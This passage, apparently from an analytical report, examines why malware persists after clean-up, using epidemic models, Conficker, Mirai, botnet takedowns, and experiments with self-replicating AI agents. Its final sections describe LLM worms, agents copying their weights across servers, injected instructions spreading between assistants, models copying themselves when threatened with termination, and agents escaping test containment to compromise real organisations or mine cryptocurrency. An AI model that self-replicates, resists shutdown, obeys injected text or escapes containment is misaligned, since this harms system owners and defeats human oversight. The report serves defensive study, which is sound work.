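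| 7 | 2 | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |

Extra replicas quickly reduce the independent risk but cannot bring the total risk below 2 per cent. With four replicas, the independent risk of 1.4 per cent a week still gives a service about an even chance of failing at least once in a year.

The obvious remedy is to have different teams write different versions of the software. A blog review of Castro and Liskov's original protocol, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), warns that this is difficult and does not always work, because developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places. Different versions are still better than identical ones, since an intruder then has to find several flaws or get lucky and find one the versions share.

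Replication also protects the accuracy of a service better than its secrets. Each replica has a full copy of the data, so an intruder who controls one of four can read all the surveyors' tender prices, though they cannot change them. Secret sharing avoids this, but staff can't easily edit a drawing that exists only as shares on seven machines. Both methods work best for small, critical services, such as the one that holds a firm's signing keys, and do little to protect six hundred laptops.

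### An epidemic with an outside source

To model infections across large numbers of ordinary computers, researchers have borrowed equations from epidemiology. Ghosh and Kumar (2026), in *Internet malware propagation*, trace the approach to a 1991 model by Kephart and White, in which every machine is either infected or vulnerable, and a cleaned machine is immediately vulnerable again. In the basic version, a machine can catch the infection only from another machine in the same network, so the model omits a persistent intruder's ability to reinfect it from outside.

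He, Luczak and Ross (2024), in *Cutoff for the logistic SIS epidemic model with self-infection*, analyse the version with an outside source, which they compare to animals that carry a human disease. If i is the infected share of the network, it changes over time according to

di/dt = (βi + ε)(1 − i) − δi.

The uninfected share is 1 − i. Each uninfected machine faces two risks per day: βi from infected machines inside the network, which grows as the infection spreads, and ε from outside, which exists even when the network is clean. The last term represents staff cleaning a fraction δ of the infected machines per day. If δ is 0.5, a machine stays infected for two days on average.

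The infected share stops changing when new infections and cleaning balance.

1. Setting di/dt to zero gives (βi + ε)(1 − i) = δi.
2. Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives βi² − (β − δ − ε)i − ε = 0.
3. The solution that is not negative is i = [(β − δ − ε) + √((β − δ − ε)² + 4βε)] / (2β).

With β = 0.2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the equilibrium infected share is (−0.31 + √0.1041)/0.4, or about 3.2 per cent. If staff clean more slowly, with δ = 0.1, it is (0.09 + √0.0161)/0.4, or about 54 per cent. He and colleagues show that the infected share moves steadily towards its equilibrium from any starting point.

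| Cleaning rate (δ) | Outside rate 0.01 | Outside rate 0.001 | No outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per day | 3.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.1 per day | 54% | 50% | 50% |

The infected share can settle at zero only if ε is zero, because di/dt equals ε when the network is completely clean (i = 0). Even without an outside source, staff can clear an existing infection only if they clean at least as fast as it spreads internally. In the second row, cleaning is slower than internal spread, so the infection sustains itself.

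#### What this means for local eradication

If the surveying firm has 600 computers and cleans infected ones quickly, about 19 are infected at any time. Each day, staff clean nine or ten computers and the same number become infected. About six of the new infections come from outside the firm, and the rest come from other computers within it.

Suppose the firm then removes every foothold in its network on the same day, but β, δ and ε stay the same. After a week, the equation gives 17 infected computers, which is nearly the old level. With the slower cleaning rate, it gives 56 after a week and about 280 after a month. In both cases, the number eventually settles at the same level as it would have without the clean-up.

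The firm can change the long-run infected share only by changing the rates. If the cleaning rate δ is higher than the internal spread rate β, and the outside infection rate ε is small, the infected share is roughly ε/(δ − β), so halving ε roughly halves the number of infected computers. Staff could lower ε by requiring a second login step or by cutting an unsafe connection to a supplier. Doubling the cleaning rate from 0.5 to 1 reduces the infected share from 3.2 to 1.2 per cent, but no cleaning rate brings it to zero.

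The equation describes averages, and a small network can be clean for a while by chance. He and colleagues note that once the last infection has gone, a network of N machines waits 1/(Nε) days on average for the next one. That is four hours for 600 computers with an outside infection rate, ε, of 0.01, and 50 days for a branch office with 20 computers and a rate of 0.001. Local eradication is possible in this model, but it lasts only until the next infection from outside. Defenders can lengthen that wait by lowering ε.

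Missed footholds lower the cleaning rate, δ. If staff reinstall a laptop but leave a stolen password in use, they have not fully cleaned it, so the true δ is lower than the recorded one. The outside rate covers re-entry and fresh intrusion. A firm that can't tell these from re-emergence through a missed foothold may spend its money on the wrong problem.

#### Machines that are not alike

The equation treats all machines as equal, which is its main weakness for targeted intrusions. An infected share of 3 per cent could mean 19 laptops in the drawing office, or 18 laptops and the domain controller. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) similarly criticises an epidemic model that gives every connection the same chance of infection and removes infected machines permanently, ignoring each machine's specific weaknesses and persistent attackers.

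The outside rate may not be constant either. An intruder might use what they steal from the firm to attack it more effectively, or give up after several failures. *Epidemic Thresholds with External Agents* (2013) shows that when internal spread is weak, an infection remains under control if outside pressure stays limited, but takes off if that pressure rises in proportion to the number already infected.

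### Fitting the models to data

Two studies from 2026 fit epidemic equations to records of real malware. *E-UDE* (Kumar, Ghosh and Kumar, 2026) uses data on the Code Red worm, which infected hundreds of thousands of internet servers in 2001. A monitoring system recorded the worm's attempts to find new victims, and the study summarises these records in half-hour steps.

Their model includes outside attacks, incomplete cleaning (staff remove the worm but leave the machine unpatched), the defenders' response, network congestion and a small neural network that learns whatever the equations miss. A simpler equation, with an outside source but no separate terms for response or congestion, followed the shape of the outbreak well, with a correlation of 0.95, but got its size badly wrong. Its typical error was about 2,326, against 784 for the full model.

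Kumar and colleagues then changed the strength of the outside attacks in the fitted model. Halving it considerably reduced both the peak and the total number of infections, and doubling it roughly doubled them. At five and ten times the original strength, the increase levelled off because few uninfected machines were left. The simple equation behaves similarly at low values of ε, where doubling ε from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the infected share from 3.2 to 6.0 per cent. In another test, a much stronger defence cut the total number of infections by 42 per cent but left about 1,100 of 91,440 machines infected at the end.

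These results are weaker evidence for the outside source than they look. Kumar and colleagues build the outside-attack signal from the same record of worm activity that the model is supposed to reproduce, so a close fit is not surprising. The fitted rate of internal spread is also tiny, about 0.003 per hour against a cleaning rate of 1.4, so nearly all infections in the model come from that signal. Kumar and colleagues also fitted the model to the Witty worm of 2004, with a small error. Both worms spread as fast as possible, without concealing their activity.

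Ghosh and Kumar's model, by comparison, has no outside source of infection. Recovered machines can become vulnerable again, but they can only catch the infection through contact with an infected machine. The network can therefore reach a stable state with no infection, provided that each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average. In these models, vulnerable machines rule out lasting eradication only when there is also a source of infection that the defenders cannot reach.

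In a simulation of a billion devices, about 800 million are infected at the peak if nobody intervenes. Only protecting uninfected devices still leaves the peak in the hundreds of millions, while only cleaning infected ones leaves it on the order of 100,000. Doing both keeps it below 150. These figures depend on assumed rates and would change if infections kept arriving from outside.

When Ghosh and Kumar fitted the model to Windows malware data, it reproduced the running total reasonably well but missed some of the daily numbers towards the end. They let the rate of spread change every week and had no data on what defenders did. A model that flexible can fit many different curves, so the fit is weak evidence that recovered machines relapse at the assumed rate.

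Researchers have started to apply the same equations to AI agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) combines measured infection rates with assumed cleaning rates. Even when cleaning is much heavier than expected, between 37 and 58 per cent of the agents in the model stay infected. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adds agents that begin to misbehave spontaneously, which has the same effect as an outside source of infection, but it does not measure how often this happens.

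None of these studies measures ε for a persistent intruder. Measuring it would require following individual machines for months, recording when their owners clean them and when the infection returns, and working out whether each return came from outside or from something the owners missed.

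## Clean-up when infected machines belong to others

The outside source of infection in the epidemic model is often many computers, routers and cameras that belong to other people. The surveyors can rebuild every machine they own, but they have no authority over an infected camera in a stranger's living room, and the stranger may not know it is infected.

Public health uses two terms, elimination and eradication, for success against an infection of this kind. A country has eliminated a disease when nobody catches it there any longer, but vaccination has to continue because the disease still exists elsewhere. A disease is eradicated when nobody catches it anywhere. Smallpox is the only human disease to have been eradicated, and routine vaccination against it has stopped.

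Local elimination of malicious software means that no infected machine remains within a stated boundary, such as a country or an internet provider's network, though some remain outside it. Global eradication means that no infected machine remains anywhere and the infection does not start again, so defenders can drop their precautions against it. Evicting an intruder from a single firm can achieve only local elimination.

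### Conficker after six years

The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched. Two months later, a third of machines still lacked the patch. An updated version also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords.

Every day, infected computers tried to contact 250 new internet domains, and the attackers had to register only one to send instructions. A group of companies and researchers worked out the list and registered or blocked the domains first. They pointed many of the domains at their own servers, a technique called sinkholing. This cut off the attackers but did not remove the worm. Two mistakes in March 2009 let the attackers update some of the computers, but they later abandoned the botnet (the network of infected machines).

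It also left an unusually good record of clean-up, because the attackers were no longer influencing the numbers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare 62 countries:

1. They counted the distinct internet addresses that contacted the sinkhole each hour. A weekly count would have included many German computers several times, because providers there typically change a customer's address every 24 hours.
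2. They divided the count by the country's number of broadband subscribers.
3. They fitted a curve that rises to a peak and then declines by a constant percentage. After the peak, the number of infections at time t is H × e^(−γ(t − t_P)), where H is the number at the peak, t_P is the time of the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline.

The curves fit the data closely in every country. The median γ was 0.009, which means that infections fell by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37 per cent, a year. They fell by about 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50 per cent in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At 37 per cent a year, a million infections would take almost 30 years to fall to one.

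These rates measure the decline net of new infections. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings, while others caught the worm again soon after cleaning their computers. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, relayed reports from organisations whose cleaned machines were reinfected after a restart. People were therefore probably cleaning machines faster than the 37 per cent suggests.

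#### National programmes

Seven of the countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national programmes or similar arrangements to collect data on infected machines, pass it to internet providers and help customers clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections declined faster in these countries than in the others. The p-value for the difference in rates of decline was 0.54, so if the programmes had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time.

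The test could easily miss a modest benefit because one group had only seven countries. A large benefit would probably have been visible, but these countries were scattered across the whole range of results.

The programmes may have failed because providers did not act on the data. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had sent Conficker reports to providers. The providers may have seen little reason to spend money on a botnet that nobody controlled. That would have been short-sighted, because a computer that still has Conficker is open to other infections. About 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs. Shared and changing addresses may inflate this figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6 per cent.

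A country's level of digital development and its rate of software piracy mattered more, together explaining 78 per cent of the variation in peak infections per vulnerable user. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, which would otherwise have patched the flaw.

In many countries, Conficker also disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista, the systems it mostly infected. Some of its decline may therefore have come from people throwing away old computers, and owners of infected computers seem to have replaced them later than average.

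### Mirai and quarantine by internet providers

Mirai infects internet-connected devices such as cameras, video recorders and routers, often by trying their default passwords. It normally stays in working memory, so a restart removes it but leaves the device as vulnerable as before.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, traced more than 87 per cent of infected addresses to home broadband networks, where the internet provider is often the only party that can identify the owner. They worked with a European provider that quarantined customers with infected devices. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved websites and saw a warning with clean-up instructions when they opened a browser. Most could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about the steps they had taken.

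Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an email with the same advice, or no notice for 14 days. They then watched for further signs of Mirai using daily reports from Shadowserver (a non-profit security organisation), decoy devices, and about 300,000 unused internet addresses, which receive Mirai's traffic as it scans for new devices to infect. They counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if no sign of infection appeared in the following 21 days.

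They also followed 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier with a less clear message, and two of the provider's other networks, where nobody received a notice.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial: quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Trial: email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Trial: no notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Earlier quarantine | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
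| Cheaper consumer brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine helped, although the trial was small. Three of the 40 quarantined customers were still infected after two weeks, compared with 11 of the 43 who received no notice. Email notices made no measurable difference, perhaps because many customers never noticed them. Only half of the emailed customers who were interviewed remembered receiving one.

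Restarts partly explain the high clean-up rate among customers who received no notice. In that group, 37 per cent of the infections appeared only once or twice and vanished within an hour. Business customers probably leave their devices on for longer, which would explain their lower rate.

#### Why so few infections came back

Only 5 of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group showed signs of infection again during the following five months, and restarts don't explain why so few did. In a laboratory, Çetin and colleagues infected seven vulnerable devices with Mirai, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. The restart cleared Mirai from the memory of all seven, but six were reinfected, on average within an hour. One of them, a router, was reinfected in less than two minutes. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours.

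Some customers had removed the weakness. Of the 60 who remembered reading the notice, 22 said they had disconnected a device and 22 said they had changed a password. Some misunderstood the problem. About a third of the quarantined customers told the provider they had run antivirus software on their PC, which does not clean an infected camera. Many of them had also disconnected a device.

This explanation is incomplete because most customers who received no advice also stayed clean for at least three weeks. Alternatively, different malware may have taken over some of the devices. Monitoring of the unused addresses identified Mirai by a quirk in its traffic, so it could have missed a successor without that quirk. Çetin and colleagues cannot rule this out, but the overall level of Mirai stayed roughly constant and none of the customers reappeared in the other two sources. They call the low reinfection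 rate a mystery. The low rate is good evidence that visible Mirai infections rarely returned, but weaker evidence that the devices were secure.

### Newer measurements

*Am I Infected?* (2025) reports on a service that lets people test their home network for infected or vulnerable devices. The service notified 171 users of an infection, and 67 of them tested again at least a day later. Of those 67, 59 (88 per cent) were clean, but the users who tested again were probably the most conscientious. If nobody else cleaned anything, the rate across all 171 would be only 35 per cent. Among users who were warned of a vulnerability and tested again, only half had fixed one.

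Other botnets also seem to return more readily than Mirai did in the Dutch researchers' trial. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) studied Hajime and Mozi, two botnets of household and office devices, and found that their sizes were stable. Most of the apparent arrivals and departures were due to restarts, and the same devices generally stayed infected.

The Mozi botnet needs no central server, because each infected device stores a copy of the malware and passes it on. In late 2023, someone sent the devices an update that removed Mozi's original program and installed a harmless replacement. Nobody has established whether the botnet's creators or the Chinese authorities were responsible.

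Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, nevertheless counted an average of 12,501 infected devices a day over ten months in 2025. Earlier studies had found about 17,000 in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. These counts don't show how far the number fell just after the update, but any effect on the botnet's size was modest or temporary.

Nobody appears to be running Mozi any more. Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions or instructions, and the most recent flaw Mozi exploits dates from 2022. It survives because enough devices still have the old flaws. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014, perhaps because somebody had connected a batch of outdated devices. Mozi has outlasted its removal without adapting, whereas an AI agent that copies itself might be able to adapt.

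### What came back after three takedowns

Conficker and Mozi kept running without operators. In the next three cases, the authorities deleted the malware from many machines, but most or all of the operators remained free.

#### Emotet

Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to infected Windows computers. In January 2021 police in Europe and North America seized its servers. Later that month they began using them to send infected computers a file timed to uninstall the malware on 25 April.

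The effect lasted about ten months. In November 2021 a new version of Emotet began to appear on computers already infected with TrickBot, another type of malware. The operators could start again from a different group's infections, so they did not need any of the machines that police had cleaned. People also still opened attachments from strangers, so the original weakness remained.

#### The routers used by Volt Typhoon

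Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, hid the origin of its attacks by sending them through other people's routers. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, removed the KV Botnet malware from hundreds of routers in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. SecurityWeek reports that the FBI deleted the malware through the botnet's command channel. The American Hospital Association's *FBI and DOJ disrupt campaign targeting critical infrastructure* (2024) adds that the FBI also blocked the routers from contacting the machines that controlled them. Most of the routers were too old to receive security updates, so their owners could not patch them.

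The operators reacted within days. *KV-botnet*, a report by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, describes them contacting 3,045 devices between 8 and 11 December. About 2,100 were NetGear ProSAFE firewalls, a third of all such firewalls online. Black Lotus Labs puts the reinfection rate at about 21 per cent, based on devices that communicated with the attackers' server on several days, but this does not prove that each was reinfected.

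Lumen stopped carrying traffic to the botnet's servers. Its researchers saw no new servers in January 2024 and concluded that the main part of the botnet was inert. Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* still described it as largely defunct in June 2026.

A sister network called JDY, which searches the internet for vulnerable systems, shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by January 2024 but had more than 1,500 again by June 2026. It had previously consisted of two models of Cisco router, but by then it included devices from several other manufacturers. The FBI probably did not target JDY directly, so its recovery does not simply mean that the clean-up failed.

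It may also explain reports that the main botnet had returned. In late 2024, SC Media reported that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding the KV Botnet and in little over a month had compromised nearly 30 per cent of the Cisco RV320 and RV325 routers visible online. But JDY used those two models, and the report gives "JDYFJ" as another name for the botnet.

The operators' customers could also use other networks. In *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, Uren (2026) counts two further US operations against Chinese espionage networks, one in September 2024 and one around the start of September 2026. Uren describes a cycle in which one side disrupts the networks and the other rebuilds them.

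#### PlugX

The version of PlugX in this case spread between Windows computers on USB drives. Researchers at the French security company Sekoia had taken over an address that infected computers contacted for instructions. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) reports that 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses contacted it each day, and 2.5 million from more than 170 countries over six months.

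This version of PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. French police and Sekoia led an international operation to send the command, and the FBI tested it before using it in the United States. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. The FBI did this under nine warrants, the first from August 2024 and the last of which expired on 3 January 2025.

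Much of the infection was outside the FBI's reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, but disinfection took place in only ten. Sekoia's system sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses, nearly 11 per address, so many computers may have shared an address or received the command more than once.

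USB drives were another gap because the command could clean a drive only if it was plugged into an infected computer at the time, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. An infected drive left in a desk drawer could start the infection again. Mustang Panda, the Chinese group behind this version, also remained free. The Justice Department advised owners to use antivirus software and install updates to prevent reinfection. Its announcement gives no later count of infections, so it is unknown how long the effect lasted.

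### Local elimination and global eradication

None of these efforts achieved global eradication. That would require removing the last infected machine and preventing anyone from releasing the malware again, and the second condition may be impossible to meet. Mirai's source code is public, for example, so somebody could use it to build a new botnet even after the last infected camera was gone.

Whether the efforts achieved local elimination depends on how much of the network counts as local. Mirai disappeared from most of the quarantined homes and did not return while the researchers were watching. Across the provider's consumer network, however, the number of infected customers fell only from about 150 a day to fewer than 80.

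The FBI came closest to eliminating an infection nationwide with the main part of the KV Botnet, though Black Lotus Labs inferred the botnet's end largely from inactive control servers and did not inspect every router. The 4,258 PlugX deletions greatly reduced infections in the United States but may not have eliminated them, because a computer that was switched off throughout the operation could not receive the deletion command.

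## What experiments show about AI agents that copy themselves

Conficker, Mozi and PlugX could do only what they were programmed to do, so a defender who had analyzed one copy knew how the others would behave. An AI agent, a language model with tools that let it run commands, can try something different on each machine. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether such agents can spread like worms.

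A self-copying AI agent can install a working copy of itself on another machine and start it without human help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the copy into weights, a harness and a prompt. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they can fill more than 100 gigabytes. The harness is ordinary software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The prompt contains the agent's instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, where the models cannot copy them, but anyone can download an open-weight model.

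In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute ran early tests of seven leading models on the separate steps of self-replication. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access.

### A worm on 33 machines

In the longest-running test, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a Canadian-led team built a worm around a 2025 open-weight model that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that stood in for a company's servers, workstations and connected devices, and left it alone for seven days.

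On average, the worm gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4 of them. Guan and colleagues give 23.1 as 73.8 per cent of the network, but it is 70 per cent of the network's 33 machines. They seem to have divided instead by 31.3, the number of weaknesses the worm correctly identified.

Only 44 per cent of attempts gained administrator rights. The rest usually failed because the model chose a sensible approach but wrote faulty code. The worm made up for this by trying again. Its copies shared the passwords they found, and when one copy stopped attacking a machine, another could start afresh. Spreading to half the network took about five days, which is slow for a worm, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model.

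The network was easy to attack because Guan and colleagues had planted at least one weakness on every machine, every machine could reach every other, and no security software was running. They had also built tools that handled most of the copying, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried this unaided. With the tools, it started a copy on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. Guan and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether the worm could find a few weak machines in a well-protected network or survive while defenders were looking for it.

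In other ways, the researchers limited the worm. They gave it no means of hiding because they did not want to build a tool a criminal could use, and it left obvious traces on the network. A less scrupulous designer could tell the same model to erase logs and imitate normal traffic.

The worm could also use information published after its model was trained. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026. The worm received the public descriptions while running, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching a single flaw, which stopped older worms, would therefore not stop a worm of this kind. However, most machines had only one or two planted weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't show how often the worm could get back into a machine after a patch.

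#### Where the language model ran

None of the copies in the main runs had its own language model. Guan and colleagues did not have enough GPUs to put real ones in all 15 networks, so they ran the model on a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the networks. Each copy sent its requests to the copy that had created it, and the requests were passed back this way until they reached the machine where the worm had started.

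In the main runs of Guan and colleagues' worm, every request went through the first machine, so disconnecting it would presumably have left all the other copies unable to decide what to do next. The paper's claim that the worm has no single point of failure describes its design, in which copies on machines with GPUs can serve the rest.

A separate test covered the missing step on the five machines meant to have GPUs. The worm already had administrator passwords and only had to install itself together with a working language model. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69 per cent). This is good evidence that a fully independent copy is possible, though nobody has observed many such copies spreading for a week.

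The shared pool may also explain why the number of infected machines rose roughly linearly at first and then slowed, whereas an epidemic normally accelerates at the start. New copies in these runs added targets and passwords but no computing power. A worm that captured many GPUs might speed up as it spread, and one that began with a single GPU might start more slowly than this one did.

### Copying after a break-in

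Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran a shorter test more than 1,000 times. An agent had to break into one server, copy a language model onto it and get the copy to answer a question.

The best success rate rose from 6 per cent with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, to 81 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15 per cent of all runs.

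| Model | Runs without a refusal | Gained administrator rights | Copied the weights | Started a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

Successive Claude models got better at moving very large files and setting up unfamiliar software, but not at breaking in, because the oldest of them already took over the server every time. A specialist quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers this trend the new part of the study. Both companies have released stronger models since, so the rates are probably out of date.

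The 81 per cent figure is for Claude installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, because it could not copy its own weights. The result shows that a capable agent can install another model, in this case one less capable than itself. The last row of the table is better evidence of self-copying in the strict sense, because Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one GPU, installed its own weights.

Qwen3.6-27B also completed a chain of copies. Air and colleagues started it once, on a rented machine in Canada, and it copied itself to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India, each with a different weakness. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers stopped the experiment there, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

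One complete chain is too few to show how reliable chains are, but a separate series with the larger Qwen model measured the success rate at each stage: 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. An agent with only one attempt at each stage would complete all three about once in a thousand tries. Agents outside a laboratory could try repeatedly, which made a large difference for Guan and colleagues' worm.

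These targets were easier than most of those Guan and colleagues used. Each server had a single simple flaw and no defences, and it stored the login details the agent needed next. The prompt named the server to attack. Every target also had the GPUs and disk space needed to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle to spread in the real world.

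A transfer of 119 gigabytes is hard to hide in a firm like the surveyors', where nobody runs AI models, but it would not stand out at a company that moves such files every day. The agents used several methods of transfer and set up each copy differently, so a search for the files found on one machine might miss the copy on the next. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so responders who examine machines one by one would quickly fall behind.

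### Small models on household devices

A copy that needs a powerful GPU can run on few machines. Researchers at Anthropic therefore asked whether a smaller model could run on the cheap devices that Mirai and similar botnets infect. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude that small models may be months away from copying themselves across such devices.

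*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes several tests. In the first, the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion parameters, or weights, among them. No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, an answer of 500 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) would take about 21 minutes. The researchers installed the model themselves, so this test showed only that the hardware was sufficient.

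In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. This ability to adapt is the biggest difference between an agent and ordinary malware, which usually fails on a device its author did not plan for.

The third test came closest to a worm. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a simulated network of eight Android devices on which an agent had to find the other machines, copy itself over and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and, according to the Chinese news report *Claude团队又搞事* (华尔街见闻, 2026), seven in the fifth. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not complete the whole sequence.

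The same Chinese report says that GLM-5.2 was spreading a model with only 8 billion parameters. If so, this test has the same limitation as Claude's 81 per cent result. It shows that a large model can spread a small one, but the small models that fit on such devices could not yet complete the job themselves.

When each generation of small models left notes for the next, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent. The weights stayed the same, so responders who studied an early copy could underestimate later ones.

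#### How much the tests left out

Some security experts thought Anthropic had overstated its results. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" in a post on X. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that the target devices required no password. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the complete process worked only in simplified tests with some protections removed.

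Kurtzer is right about what the tests showed, and Zhou and Freeman largely agree. Saxton quotes them as calling the results an upper bound and saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But the missing password matters less than it seems, because ordinary malware has already done what this test skipped. 华尔街见闻 mentions Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them cheap Android boxes and routers. The orders to spread also matter little if the threat is a criminal who would give the same orders.

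Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to be slow, with the number of infected devices doubling over a period of days. The television boxes are slow enough to make this plausible. If an attack on one device took 200 steps of 500 tokens each, the 15 boxes would need about three days to generate the text. Even with a doubling time of three days, one infected device would become about 25 in two weeks, a thousand in a month and a million in two months.

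Zhou and Freeman also project that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, provided that small models keep improving at their past rate. On 5 December, that deadline was more than three weeks away. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 could pass the same simplified test, but this would not show that it could spread among strangers' televisions. Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards.

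### Infections that consist of text

Some infections can spread between AI agents without copying a model. *AgentWorm* describes one that spreads between installations of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 40,000 active installations. The infection is text in the files that define how an assistant behaves. An infected assistant follows the text and passes it on to other assistants, which already have their own models. The epidemic model described earlier used the infection rates measured in this paper.

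The project page for *ClawWorm*, which appears to be the same study under another name, gives results from 1,800 trials with four models.

| Model running the assistant | Infection persisted | Assistant carried out the instructions | Infection spread | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
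| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Failure rates varied widely between models, but even the most resistant one failed in 40 per cent of trials. In one version, the text told the assistant to fetch further instructions from an outside address, so an attacker could change the assistant's behaviour without infecting it again.

An infected assistant does not meet the strict definition of a self-copying agent, because the infecting text cannot do anything without a model already there. For responders, the infection is more like the surveyors' false backup account, a small entry in a legitimate system. If the owner reinstalled the assistant or switched to a better model but kept the old instruction files, the infection would probably remain. Comparing those files with a known-good copy would be a better way to find it.

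### Whether agents copy themselves unasked

In the experiments with worms, people told the agents to spread. Researchers have separately studied whether an agent would copy itself for its own reasons. Air and colleagues call this propensity, as opposed to capability.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a risk assessment from Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes self-replication among five main dangers of advanced AI. This includes agents copying themselves when threatened with termination. Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose work Air and colleagues summarise, gave models access to a computer cluster and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to copy themselves.

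It is unclear how far such behaviour carries over to ordinary use, because the researchers create the pressure and provide the means. Air and colleagues also cite the AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own tests, although the success rate on its replication tasks rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. There is currently more evidence for the worry that a person will deliberately release such an agent than for the worry that an agent will copy itself unprompted.

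Responders need to know whether anyone can find and remove an agent's copies once they exist, but propensity tests only measure whether the agent will try to make them.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

Agents have already reached real systems by accident. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the open internet during security tests and compromised three real organisations. One model uploaded malware that 15 systems downloaded and ran before it was removed. Anthropic called this a failure of containment and contrasted the incidents with one in which OpenAI's models escaped isolation by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Live Science mentions an earlier case in which an experimental agent built by researchers linked to Alibaba left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency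 without permission.

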